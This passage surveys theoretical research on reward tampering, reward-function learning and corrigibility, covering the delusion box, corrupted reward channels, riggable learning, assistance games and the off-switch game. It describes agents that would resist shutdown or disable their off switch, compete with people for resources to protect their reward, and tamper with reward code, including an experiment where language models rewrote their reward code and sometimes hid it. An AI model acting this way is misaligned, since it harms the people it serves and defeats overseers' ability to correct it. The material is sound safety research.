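In a short article on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter expect that the agent would then compete with people for all available energy. People need energy to grow food, and the agent could always use more to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. The agent would gain very little from the extra protection, since raising the probability of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ adds less than a millionth of the maximum value. It would still make the effort, because its value function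 includes nothing to weigh against that gain. The conclusion could therefore change if the agent had a penalty for using resources, though Cohen says it is unclear how to build one in.

Cohen argues that even if the agent took the easier route of writing a high number directly into its own memory, it would still have to prevent people from intervening, because they would notice and shut it down the next day. He also doubts that other advanced agents would work as guards. If they too are trying to maximise reward, the tampering agent can offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they have no reason to refuse.

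Some designs avoid the conclusion by violating an assumption. An agent that cares only about the next hour has few steps in which to make up the reward it loses by running a test, and little time to gain control. Its designer still has to make sure it can't extend the hour by tampering with the clock. Another proposal puts the agent in a sealed room with the person who rewards it and ends the episode before the door opens. The agent can learn from earlier episodes but cares only about reward in the current one. It might manipulate the person for more reward, but it has no reason to make that person do anything after leaving the room.

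The argument depends mostly on its assumptions about the prior and about lasting control. The prior of a trained system is hard to inspect, and ordinary training rewards provide no information about it. Whether an agent could defeat everyone who opposed it depends on facts about the world that cannot be derived from a model of reward.

### The delusion box

The delusion box from the first section lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compare how four kinds of agent would use it.

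A reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ its expected reward if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is then worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, because Ring and Orseau generously assume the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 0.71 for r̄ = 0.6, and may use it at lower values of P. If we instead assume a reward of 0.6 with or without a box, the threshold falls to 0.6, the same as for lever Y with one pull left.

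A goal-seeking agent has a fixed utility function that gives it 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, with a discount that halves at each step. It uses the box to produce those observations sooner. If the box can produce them in three steps and reaching the goal without it takes ten, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, sets the box to produce predictable observations.

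The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many environments as possible. It learns nothing new about the world behind the box from the output of its own program. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that knowledge cannot be faked in the way reward can. The formal statement is only that the agent will not use the box consistently, and it applies only to an agent that already knows the true environment for planning purposes.

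Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement for the code is a program that sets its own reward to 0. The box can set the reward to 1 without changing the agent's other observations, so the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its original code is running and 0 otherwise. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predict a similar outcome, in which an agent that controls its reward aims only to protect that control.

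The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice because they have to replace their view of the world to get the utility they want, but may need that view to notice threats. They might look for a safe place first and then use the box.

### Corrupted reward channels

The agents in these examples maximise whatever reward they receive. One could instead build an agent that treats the received reward as evidence about a true reward and tries to maximise the true one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines when this works.

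In their model, every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. The model also covers wrong payout rules, bugs in the reward program and deliberate tampering, because only the difference between the observed and true rewards matters.

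If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can do well in every case. For rewards between 0 and 1, suppose a second world has true reward 1 − r wherever the first has r. Some corruption function produces the same observations in the second world as in the first, so the agent cannot tell the two apart.

Suppose lever X appears to give a reward of 0.6 per pull and lever Y appears to give 1. In one possible world these rewards are real, and in another they are reversed, so that X gives 0.4 and Y gives 0. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for that world. Over ten pulls, always pulling Y has a regret of 0 in the first world and 4 in the second, while always pulling X has a regret of 4 in the first and 0 in the second. Pulling each lever five times has a regret of 2 in both. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case regret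 of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe from corruption and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state, stay in any state it chooses, and find many states with high true rewards. They reject the assumption behind the previous section's 2ε bound, that the true and observed rewards never differ by more than some small ε, because it fails in all their examples. In the shower example, the error can be as large as the whole reward.

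Even then, a Bayesian agent can fail almost completely. Suppose there are 100 risky states, at most two are corrupt, and the agent has visited them all. One state seems best according to its posterior. But the agent would have made the same observations in a world where that state's true reward is only 0.01 and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. In that world, the agent settles in the state that seems best and loses 0.99 per step. This happens for almost any prior, whether the agent maximises true or observed reward. More visits do not help because they only repeat earlier observations.

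The result concerns the worst world in the class. It may be reasonable for a prior to give this world a tiny weight, but the agent cannot check this from experience.

Richer feedback can solve this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if the state corrupts the reward signal, the agent has no other evidence of the state's value. Everitt and colleagues also consider "decoupled" feedback, where the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it is good to stand in the shower.

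Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and true rewards are either 0 or 1. If the agent observes from both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, it can trust these values, because any others would require both states to be corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state. If it sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, it can rule out only the possibility that the true rewards are 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

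In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states. At most q observations can be wrong, so the majority of more than 2q observations is right. If one of these conditions holds for every state, an agent that maximises expected true reward loses almost nothing per step on average in the long run.

Careful human evaluations in a secure laboratory could meet the first condition, and stories that describe many situations could meet the second. Inferring the reward from a person's actions is less reliable, because actions mostly reveal the value of states that are easy to reach from the current one. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which an agent misreads a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person wants to be there, and never leaves.

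The guarantee depends on the limit on corruption. If an agent can corrupt every source consistently, the majority vote fails and the impossibility result applies again. The agent must also aim to maximise the true reward. An agent that maximises the observed reward could use the same feedback to find the states where that reward is most inflated.

When richer feedback is unavailable, the agent can reduce the damage by choosing at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the environment is easy in the sense above, the average loss per step is at most about 0.06. This works because the agent has many good states to choose from and no longer seeks out the few corrupt ones just because their observed rewards are highest.

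### Utilities over a learned model

Hibbard proposes to remove the incentive to use the delusion box by changing what the utility measures. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states of that model, including those it cannot observe:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) u_{q₀}(h, z).

Here q₀ is the most probable model given the history h, z is a possible sequence of its internal states, and u_{q₀}(h, z) is the utility of that sequence together with the history.

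Suppose a robot assigns a utility of 1 to a clean room and 0 to a dirty one, and initially gives a probability of 0.5 that the room is clean. Cleaning always works but reduces the robot's utility by 0.3. Its camera shows the room's condition correctly 90% of the time. If the robot looks first, it leaves the room alone when it appears clean, for an expected utility of 0.9, and cleans it when it appears dirty, for a utility of 0.7. The two appearances are equally likely, so looking first has an expected utility of 0.8.

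If the robot instead sets a delusion box to show a clean room, the image is the same whatever the room's condition. The robot knows that it set the box, so the probability that the room is clean stays at 0.5. Its best choice is to clean without looking, which is worth 0.7. The lost information therefore lowers the robot's expected utility by 0.1. An agent whose utility depended only on the image would get 1 from the same box.

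This is also why Hibbard defines the utility over actions as well as observations. Without a record of its own actions, the robot could mistakenly treat the image it had produced as evidence.

The approach requires prior assumptions about what the model will contain. For a fully known environment such as chess, a designer can write the utility directly. In the physical world, the agent must first learn its model, so the designer can only supply specifications, such as descriptions or images of people, and let the agent match them to parts of the model. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write such a utility. Hibbard suggests starting with a separate training utility that rewards learning and switching to the real one when the model is accurate enough. He supports the approach with examples but does not prove that it prevents self-delusion for a broad class of agents.

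The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who tries to dry their hair with a pistol, mistaking it for a hair dryer. Such failures are serious but much simpler than wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal.

An accurate model is still not enough, because the agent can match the specifications to the wrong part of it. Suppose the designer describes "a clean room" with a thousand photographs. The photographs fit both the state of the room and the state of the camera's image. If the agent matches them to the image, it will use the delusion box. The agent therefore still has to choose between the distal and proximal models, but now when interpreting the specification rather than when predicting the reward, and the prior again has to settle the choice.

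### Utilities over hidden states

Mennen's utility U(q, y), described earlier, applies directly to every program q that might be running the world. The delusion box cannot raise this utility by changing percepts alone, since U does not depend on what the agent perceives. But someone has to define U for every possible program, including programs that describe the world in unfamiliar terms. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* cites a 2011 paper by de Blanc on this problem. He calls it an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goal refers to things in one description of the world and the agent comes to use another. The post avoids having to translate the goal between descriptions by using reward functions that are automatically defined in every description.

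Utilities over hidden states also depend more on the prior than utilities over percepts do. Suppose two programs produce the same percepts whatever the agent does. In the first, pulling Y helps people the agent will never see, with a utility of 1. In the second, pulling Y has no effect, with a utility of 0. Pulling X has a utility of 0.6 in both. The agent pulls Y if its weight on the first program exceeds 0.6. No experience can change that weight, so the agent needs an accurate prior to choose well. With a utility over percepts, the difference between the two programs would not matter.

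### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent that cannot gain from altering its senses might still rewrite its reward function so that everything gives the maximum reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that whether it would do this depends on which function it uses to judge the future. A hedonistic agent uses the function it will have after the change. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present function, but only realistic agents take into account that the change could affect their later behaviour.

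Suppose an agent has ten pulls left, and its current function gives 0.6 for pulling lever X and 0 for pulling lever Y. It can rewrite the function to give 1 for every pull. It would then have no reason to prefer either lever, so suppose it would choose at random.

| Value function | Function used to judge the future | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The rewritten one | 10 | 6 |
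| Ignorant | The present one, expecting to keep pulling X | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one, expecting random pulls | 3 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may rewrite the function by accident. The realistic agent refuses to rewrite it because, by its present standards, its future self would then waste half the pulls. Hibbard similarly proves that, under some usual assumptions, an agent will not choose to modify its utility function.

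In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend that an agent judge imagined futures by its present reward function, which they call "current-RF optimization". This requires a reward function that the agent can apply to those futures, which is straightforward for a computed reward but not for one that a person decides on and sends to the agent. A realistic agent also needs an accurate model of how its own behaviour would change.

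The same stability is a disadvantage if the present function is wrong. In the example, the realistic agent would object just as much if its designer wanted to make it pull Y, because its present function gives Y no value.

An agent that judges outcomes by its present utility function may still tamper with that function's inputs. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent never changes its utility function, but it uses the delusion box to alter its observations because the function scores those observations. A designer could remove the incentives to rewrite the function and to falsify observations by applying the present function to the states of a learned model, provided that the function refers to the right parts of the model.

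### Does training produce agents that want reward?

All the agents so far maximise a value function by definition. Developers usually train a neural network instead, and the trained network may not have reward as its goal. Alex Turner makes this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In common training methods, reward determines which of the network's past actions an update makes more likely. The network need not represent the reward or plan to obtain it. If the network never tampers with its reward signal during training, no update reinforces tampering.

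Hear This Idea compares this view of training to breeding dogs. A breeder who keeps picking the best performer from each litter will get dogs that perform well, but the dogs don't need to know the breeder's criterion. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people do not consciously pursue it.

Cohen answers that an agent in unfamiliar situations has to learn what its goal is. In a new video game, for example, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about success. It can then gain by interfering with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. A chat assistant might learn to seek replies such as "perfect, that's great", which also reach it through a physical channel. Cohen also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

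This reply is stronger for agents that keep learning from feedback than for a network whose weights no longer change. Cohen accepts that narrow training can produce an agent that simply wants to win at chess. In his terms, such an agent has an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. Turner's objection and the third assumption of the 2022 argument therefore both partly concern how training shapes the agent's expectations and goals where its data do not determine them.

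Cohen further replies that the training program for a model-based agent can use a learned model of the world to generate imagined experience and reinforce whatever earns reward there. Evolution could not prepare humans for sperm banks before they existed, but a training program with a good model could include them in the imagined experience in advance. In the same way, it could reinforce tampering that the agent has never tried. This works only if the learned model predicts that tampering would raise the reward. If the model has learned only the distal explanation, imagined tampering earns nothing and the updates do not favour it.

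Turner's objection does not apply to an agent that plans explicitly with predicted rewards, as AIXI does, because its value function contains the reward. For a network trained without such a planner, reward-seeking is one of several possible results, and which one training produces is an empirical question.

### Evidence from trained models

Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether language models would tamper with their own reward in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to game the score, starting with flattery. They then gave the models a new task that let them change the code that calculated their reward. A model trained on the whole series did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of these it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 attempts.

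The experiment shows that training on milder forms of gaming can lead to tampering that the training never rewarded. But the rate of tampering was only about 0.14%, and the researchers had chosen the earlier tasks to encourage such behaviour. The experiment also doesn't settle the dispute about goals, because the model may have been trying to increase its reward or may have learned a general habit of taking shortcuts.

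Researchers could separate these two explanations by offering a model shortcuts that leave its reward unchanged. A model with a general habit of taking shortcuts should still take some of them, while one that pursued reward would have no reason to.

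## Agents with a prior over reward functions

A designer who cannot write down the right reward function can give the agent several candidates and let it learn which one is right. The agent then needs a prior over reward functions as well as one over environments. Daniel Dewey proposed agents of this kind in 2011. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that learning goals differs from learning facts because the agent already has some goals, and these affect which answers it would prefer.

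### The value of an unknown reward function

Let ρ(R | h) be the probability that the agent gives to reward function R after a complete history h. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = Σ_h ξ^π(h) Σ_R ρ(R | h) Σ_i R(h_{1:i})

The innermost sum adds the rewards R assigns to every step of the history, including steps the agent took before it knew R was right. The middle sum averages these totals over the reward functions, using the weights the agent will have at the end. The outer sum averages over histories as before. The rule ρ, which turns histories into weights, is called a reward-learning process.

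Armstrong uses a deliberately absurd agent to show why the weights have to come from the end of the history. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people, and it can either bake one cake or kill three people. Each cake or death counts 1 under the corresponding utility function. The agent can ask which utility function is right before it acts. If it asks, it will either bake a cake for a utility of 1 or kill three people for a utility of 3, so its expected utility is 2. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people for an expected utility of 1.5, so asking is better.

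If the agent instead judges every outcome by its present weights, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, regardless of the answer it received. Asking is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 for the deaths, so the agent doesn't ask. It avoids learning because it would later act on goals it does not have now.

### A robot that sets its own goal

Armstrong's 2018 post *Reward function learning* discusses a household robot that starts in the middle of a small grid. Two uncooked pizzas are one square north, and a mud splatter is one square south. The robot cooks the pizzas or washes away the mud by entering that square. One reward function gives 0.5 for each pizza cooked, and the other gives 0.5 for washing away the mud. Both subtract 0.05 for each move except the last, when the robot walks into a wall and switches off.

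Two levers set the robot's goal. The lever one square to the west selects washing, and the lever two squares to the east selects cooking. Until the robot touches a lever, each reward function has a weight of 0.5. After that, the last lever it touched determines the reward function.

The best plan under the formula above is to cook the pizzas, walk to the cooking lever and switch off. This plan takes four penalized moves, so it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

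The robot could instead count only future rewards, since it can't change past ones. It would still plan for 0.8 and start by cooking. But once it is back in the middle, the pizzas are in the past, so it no longer has any reason to select cooking. It could earn another 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 by washing the mud and selecting washing, in either order. If it washes first, that reward is then in the past too, and the robot switches off without touching a lever. The whole history is then worth (1 + 0.5)/2 − 0.15 = 0.6. If it selects washing first, the pizzas no longer count, and after five penalised moves it ends with 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

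A third robot scores each step with the weights it has at that step. This amounts to an ordinary reward function, so the robot keeps to its plans, but it changes goals whenever doing so earns more reward. It selects cooking, cooks, selects washing and washes. This takes nine penalized moves, for a total value of 1 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 1.05. The value is higher than 0.8, even though the robot has not learned what its owner wanted.

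The first robot has a milder version of the same fault. Cooking the pizzas and switching off immediately would be worth 0.95 if cooking is the right goal and −0.05 if washing is. The robot walks to the lever instead and gets 0.8 or −0.2, which is 0.15 less under either reward function. It does this because the formula values cooking and switching off at only 0.45, and the extra moves serve only to make the cooking count in full.

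### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that rule out this behaviour to different degrees. Let e(h) = Σ_R ρ(R | h) R be the average reward function after a complete history h. A learning process is unriggable if, at every point, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows from there. The agent can still learn, but it cannot shift its expected reward function by choosing a different policy.

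A process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities η(R | μ) for reward functions in each environment μ such that

ρ(R | h) = Σ_μ η(R | μ) P(μ | h).

In that case, the environment determines how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

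- If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either of them reveals which of two possible worlds the child is in.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because neither choice makes "banker" more likely. But it is influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides the goal.
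- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask.

The rule ρ is the same in all three cases, and only the prior over environments differs.

An unriggable process can still lead an agent to act against its intended goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it is much easier to lose at chess than to win.

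Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, provided that we may enlarge the set of environments and change the prior over them without changing any predictions. In the example of the independent parents, let R_B and R_D be the two reward functions. The new process assigns 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to the world where both parents would say "banker", 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B to the world where both would say "doctor", and the average of R_B and R_D to the other two worlds. A child who hears "banker" then averages 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D with 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D, which gives R_B.

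The two processes in this theorem lead to the same behaviour, so the chess player would still swap its reward functions. The theorem shows only that we can describe this behaviour as learning facts, if we accept reward functions that no designer intended.

A practical benefit of an unriggable process is that the best policy never gives up reward with certainty under every candidate reward function. The lever robot does make this sacrifice. So does a child who knows that the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine, if the rewards for the two careers are 10 and 1 and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child asks the mother because that yields 9, while asking the father yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages would produce such a sacrifice.

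The researchers also trained agents in a small grid. Collecting money to the north earns 10 under the banker reward function, collecting a stethoscope to the south earns 1 under the doctor reward function, and each move subtracts 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The standard agent gives both goals equal weight until it hears an answer, then adopts the first one it hears. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have heard if it had gone straight to the mother, whose answer the researchers treat as correct.

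| What the agent believes about the answers | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four moves on a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids asking because the money counts for half as long as it doesn't ask. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

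The counterfactual method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour. The agent can write its own reward function on the paper. If it is instead told to maximise the function the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing on the paper. But the agent then has to work out what the person would have written, and its designer has to define "write" and "switched on" precisely.

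### How a fixed prior makes learning uninfluenceable

A joint prior w(μ, R) over environments and reward functions has the stronger property automatically, as long as the agent changes it only by Bayes' rule:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ w(μ, R) μ(h) / ξ(h).

Setting η(R | μ) to w(μ, R)/w(μ), where w(μ) is the total weight of μ, gives the definition above. The agent's actions determine what evidence it sees, but they cannot change the reward function that goes with each environment. Before the agent acts, its expected final weight on any reward function equals its current weight on that function.

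Armstrong had called this balance "conservation of expected ethics" in 2015, and noticed that it must hold given any fact about the world as well as on average. Suppose the agent with the cakes doesn't yet know which option is the easy one, of which it can make three, but will find out before it acts. If someone offers to reveal that the right option is the hard one, the agent's weights on cake and death will still average 0.5, but it expects to make only one of whatever is right. It would rather not listen, and keep an expected utility of 1.5. If an agent with a fixed joint prior expected to hear this, it would already have taken into account that the right option is the hard one, so it would gain nothing by refusing to listen.

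Suppose we replace the household robot's levers with an owner who stands two squares to the east and is equally likely to want cooking or washing. The robot has time for only one job. If it asks first, it gets 0.75 for cooking or 0.25 for washing, an average of 0.5. If it cooks without asking, it gets 0.45. It therefore asks, and it cannot bring about an answer it prefers. If the levers were still there, pushing one would give no evidence of what the owner wants, so the weights would stay the same.

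The formula for value now becomes

V(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) Σ_h μ^π(h) Σ_R η(R | μ) R(h),

where R(h) is the total reward that R gives to history h. As with the environment-dependent utilities in an earlier section, scale and weight are interchangeable here, so a designer who sets the weights without also fixing the scales of the reward functions has not yet said how much each should matter.

An uninfluenceable process is not necessarily a good one. Armstrong's post describes a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. "Do what the adult wants", "do the opposite of what the adult wants", "do what the infant says" and never learning anything are all uninfluenceable. The prior has to connect the evidence to the right reward function, and the agent cannot discover from experience that this connection is wrong. If the prior gives the true reward function zero probability,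 updating by Bayes' rule will never raise it.

### Reward as evidence about utility

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), the agent receives an ordinary reward signal but treats it as evidence about the true utility function. The reward r that the agent observes in state s may differ from the true reward, as with the corrupted reward channels described earlier. The agent has a prior C(u) over utility functions, and after observing r in state s, it keeps only those with u(s) = r.

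Treating the reward as evidence about the true utility function does not by itself prevent tampering. When the agent observes reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function that does not give s a utility of r, so its expected utility equals the reward it observes. Suppose a chess agent gives a weight of 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another under which losing is worth 1. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, only the second utility function fits the evidence. The agent therefore expects a utility of 1 from losing, which is more than the 0 that a neutral position is worth under both functions.

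Everitt and Hutter's solution compares two predictions of the reward. The first, B(r | s), is the probability that the sensor will show r in state s. The second, C(r | s), is the total prior weight of the utility functions that give s a utility of r. The agent may take only actions for which these predictions agree in every state that might result. If it fixes the sensor at 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C gives it 1/3, so the agent may not fix the sensor. It could still lose with a working sensor, but the expected utility of losing is −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction, the value of an action is the expected utility of the resulting state under the prior C, and doesn't depend on the observed reward.

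An agent that maximised that quantity directly, using its latest weights at each step, would have a reason to avoid learning, as the agent with the cakes did when it judged the future by its present weights.

The prior over utilities has to match the agent's predictions wherever the sensor works properly. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating the prior in a few states the designer knows are safe. In a toy model with 20 states and ten utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

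If the true utility function is missing from C, the test can exclude the wrong actions. Suppose losing is really worth 0, and the agent has learned to predict that its working sensor will show 0. Neither of its utility functions gives losing a value of 0, so C(0 | s) is 0 and the test excludes losing honestly. The restriction does no harm in this example, but the same mismatch could make the test exclude every useful action. A wrong utility function may also fit all the calibration states, so that the agent passes the test and pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Everitt and Hutter leave open how closely the two predictions have to match, and their theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

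### A written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same idea to the reward function itself. The designer wrote it with certain training environments in mind, so the agent should take it as evidence of what the designer wanted there. If R̃ is the written reward function and R a candidate for the true one, then

P(R | R̃) ∝ P(R) exp(β G(R, R̃)) / Z(R).

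G(R, R̃) is the true reward, as measured by R, that the designer would expect from a robot trained on R̃ in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Z(R) adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions the designer could have written. Without Z(R), the agent would favour candidate reward functions that give high rewards to everything.

In the example from "Inverse Reward Design", Alice wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function in effect gives it a penalty of zero. The training environment contains no lava, so a candidate reward function that penalises lava explains her choice of reward function as well as one that doesn't. The robot therefore keeps its prior belief about lava, despite the zero penalty she wrote down.

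Suppose a robot gains a reward of 1 from the time saved by a shortcut across lava, but loses 10 if the lava is harmful. If its prior gives probability q to the lava being harmful, the shortcut's expected reward is 1 − 10q, so the robot takes it if q is below 0.1. A robot that is uncertain about the reward function can therefore still cross harmful lava if its prior gives harm too little probability. To address this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the posterior with risk-averse planning. The next section covers worst-case rules of this kind.

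If no candidate reward function penalises lava, q is 0 and even a cautious robot drives across it. The prior doesn't need a category called "lava", however. In the harder tests, the designer builds no lava indicator, and the robot reasons about raw sensor features instead. It can then avoid lava because it is unsure how much reward those unfamiliar readings indicate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the robot has a prior over the true rewards and can approximately compute a posterior. This assumption is mathematically mild, but it doesn't ensure that the prior includes the true reward function.

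The designer wrote the reward function before the robot acted, so the robot can't influence this evidence. But the robot also gets no more of it, so to learn whether lava is harmful, it needs another source, such as a person it can ask.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an assistance game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state and both their actions. Only the human knows the parameter θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by observing the human's actions. To infer θ from those actions, the robot also needs a model of how the human would act for each value of θ.

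*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit on what the robot can infer even if the human always acts optimally. Suppose the true goal has one optimal action, while another goal has two, that action and one more. If the human picks at random among optimal actions, the shared action has a probability of 1 under the true goal and 1/2 under the other. A robot that starts with equal weights and sees the shared action gives the true goal a weight of 2/3. If both goals have the same optimal actions, the human's choice doesn't change the weights.

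The robot can learn more if the human chooses actions partly to teach it, and the robot knows this. Suppose one action is optimal for both of two possible goals, and another is optimal only for the second. A human with the second goal who wanted to teach would choose the other action, so the robot can infer the first goal when the human chooses the shared one. This inference depends more on the robot's model of the human, since it could be wrong if the human was not trying to teach.

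These games long seemed to need too much computation to solve at a realistic size. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the 2025 system AssistanceZero with the first scalable approach. AssistanceZero gave effective help in the building game *Minecraft* with more than 10^400 possible goals. If all the goals were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 bits of evidence. AssistanceZero's success is good evidence that a prior can cover a very large number of goals and still be usable. However, researchers who define the set of goals themselves can make sure that it includes the true one.

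### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to model when a robot will let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action has utility U for the human, and switching off has utility 0.

Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 2 = 6. If the human knows U and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. They compare this to the rule that free information never has a negative value.

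The robot waits only because the human's decision depends on U. If something switched the robot off at random 20% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and the robot would disable the switch.

Now let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let the human make the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Waiting is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e),

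and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). If the action is more likely good than bad, the robot therefore waits only if 1 − p is greater than e, which means that the robot is more likely to be wrong about the action than the human is to make a mistake. At p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, waiting is worth 7 and acting 6. At p = 0.95, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting 9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the second case with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

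Later work confirms this trade-off under other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two probabilities, one for the human's preference and one for whether the human acts rationally. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends information about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate U. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

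*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who do not observe everything. *The Oversight Game* reports a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, the robot may have evidence that its action is good with probability 0.95, while the human sees only a faulty warning light and is certain to press the switch. Waiting is then worth 0 and acting is worth 9. The human's decision is reasonable given what the human sees, but the robot learns nothing new about U from it.

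### What happens when the robot has finished learning

Waiting is valuable only while the robot can still learn something from the human. Suppose the probability p that the action is good is 0.8 and the human's error rate e is 0.05, so the robot waits, and the human approves the action. Approval is 19 times as likely if the action is good, so p rises to 76/77, or about 0.987. If the same choice comes up again, acting at once is worth 9.74 and waiting is worth 9.37, so the robot acts without consulting the human.

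One objection to giving an agent a prior over reward functions is that the agent will defer only while it has something to learn. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

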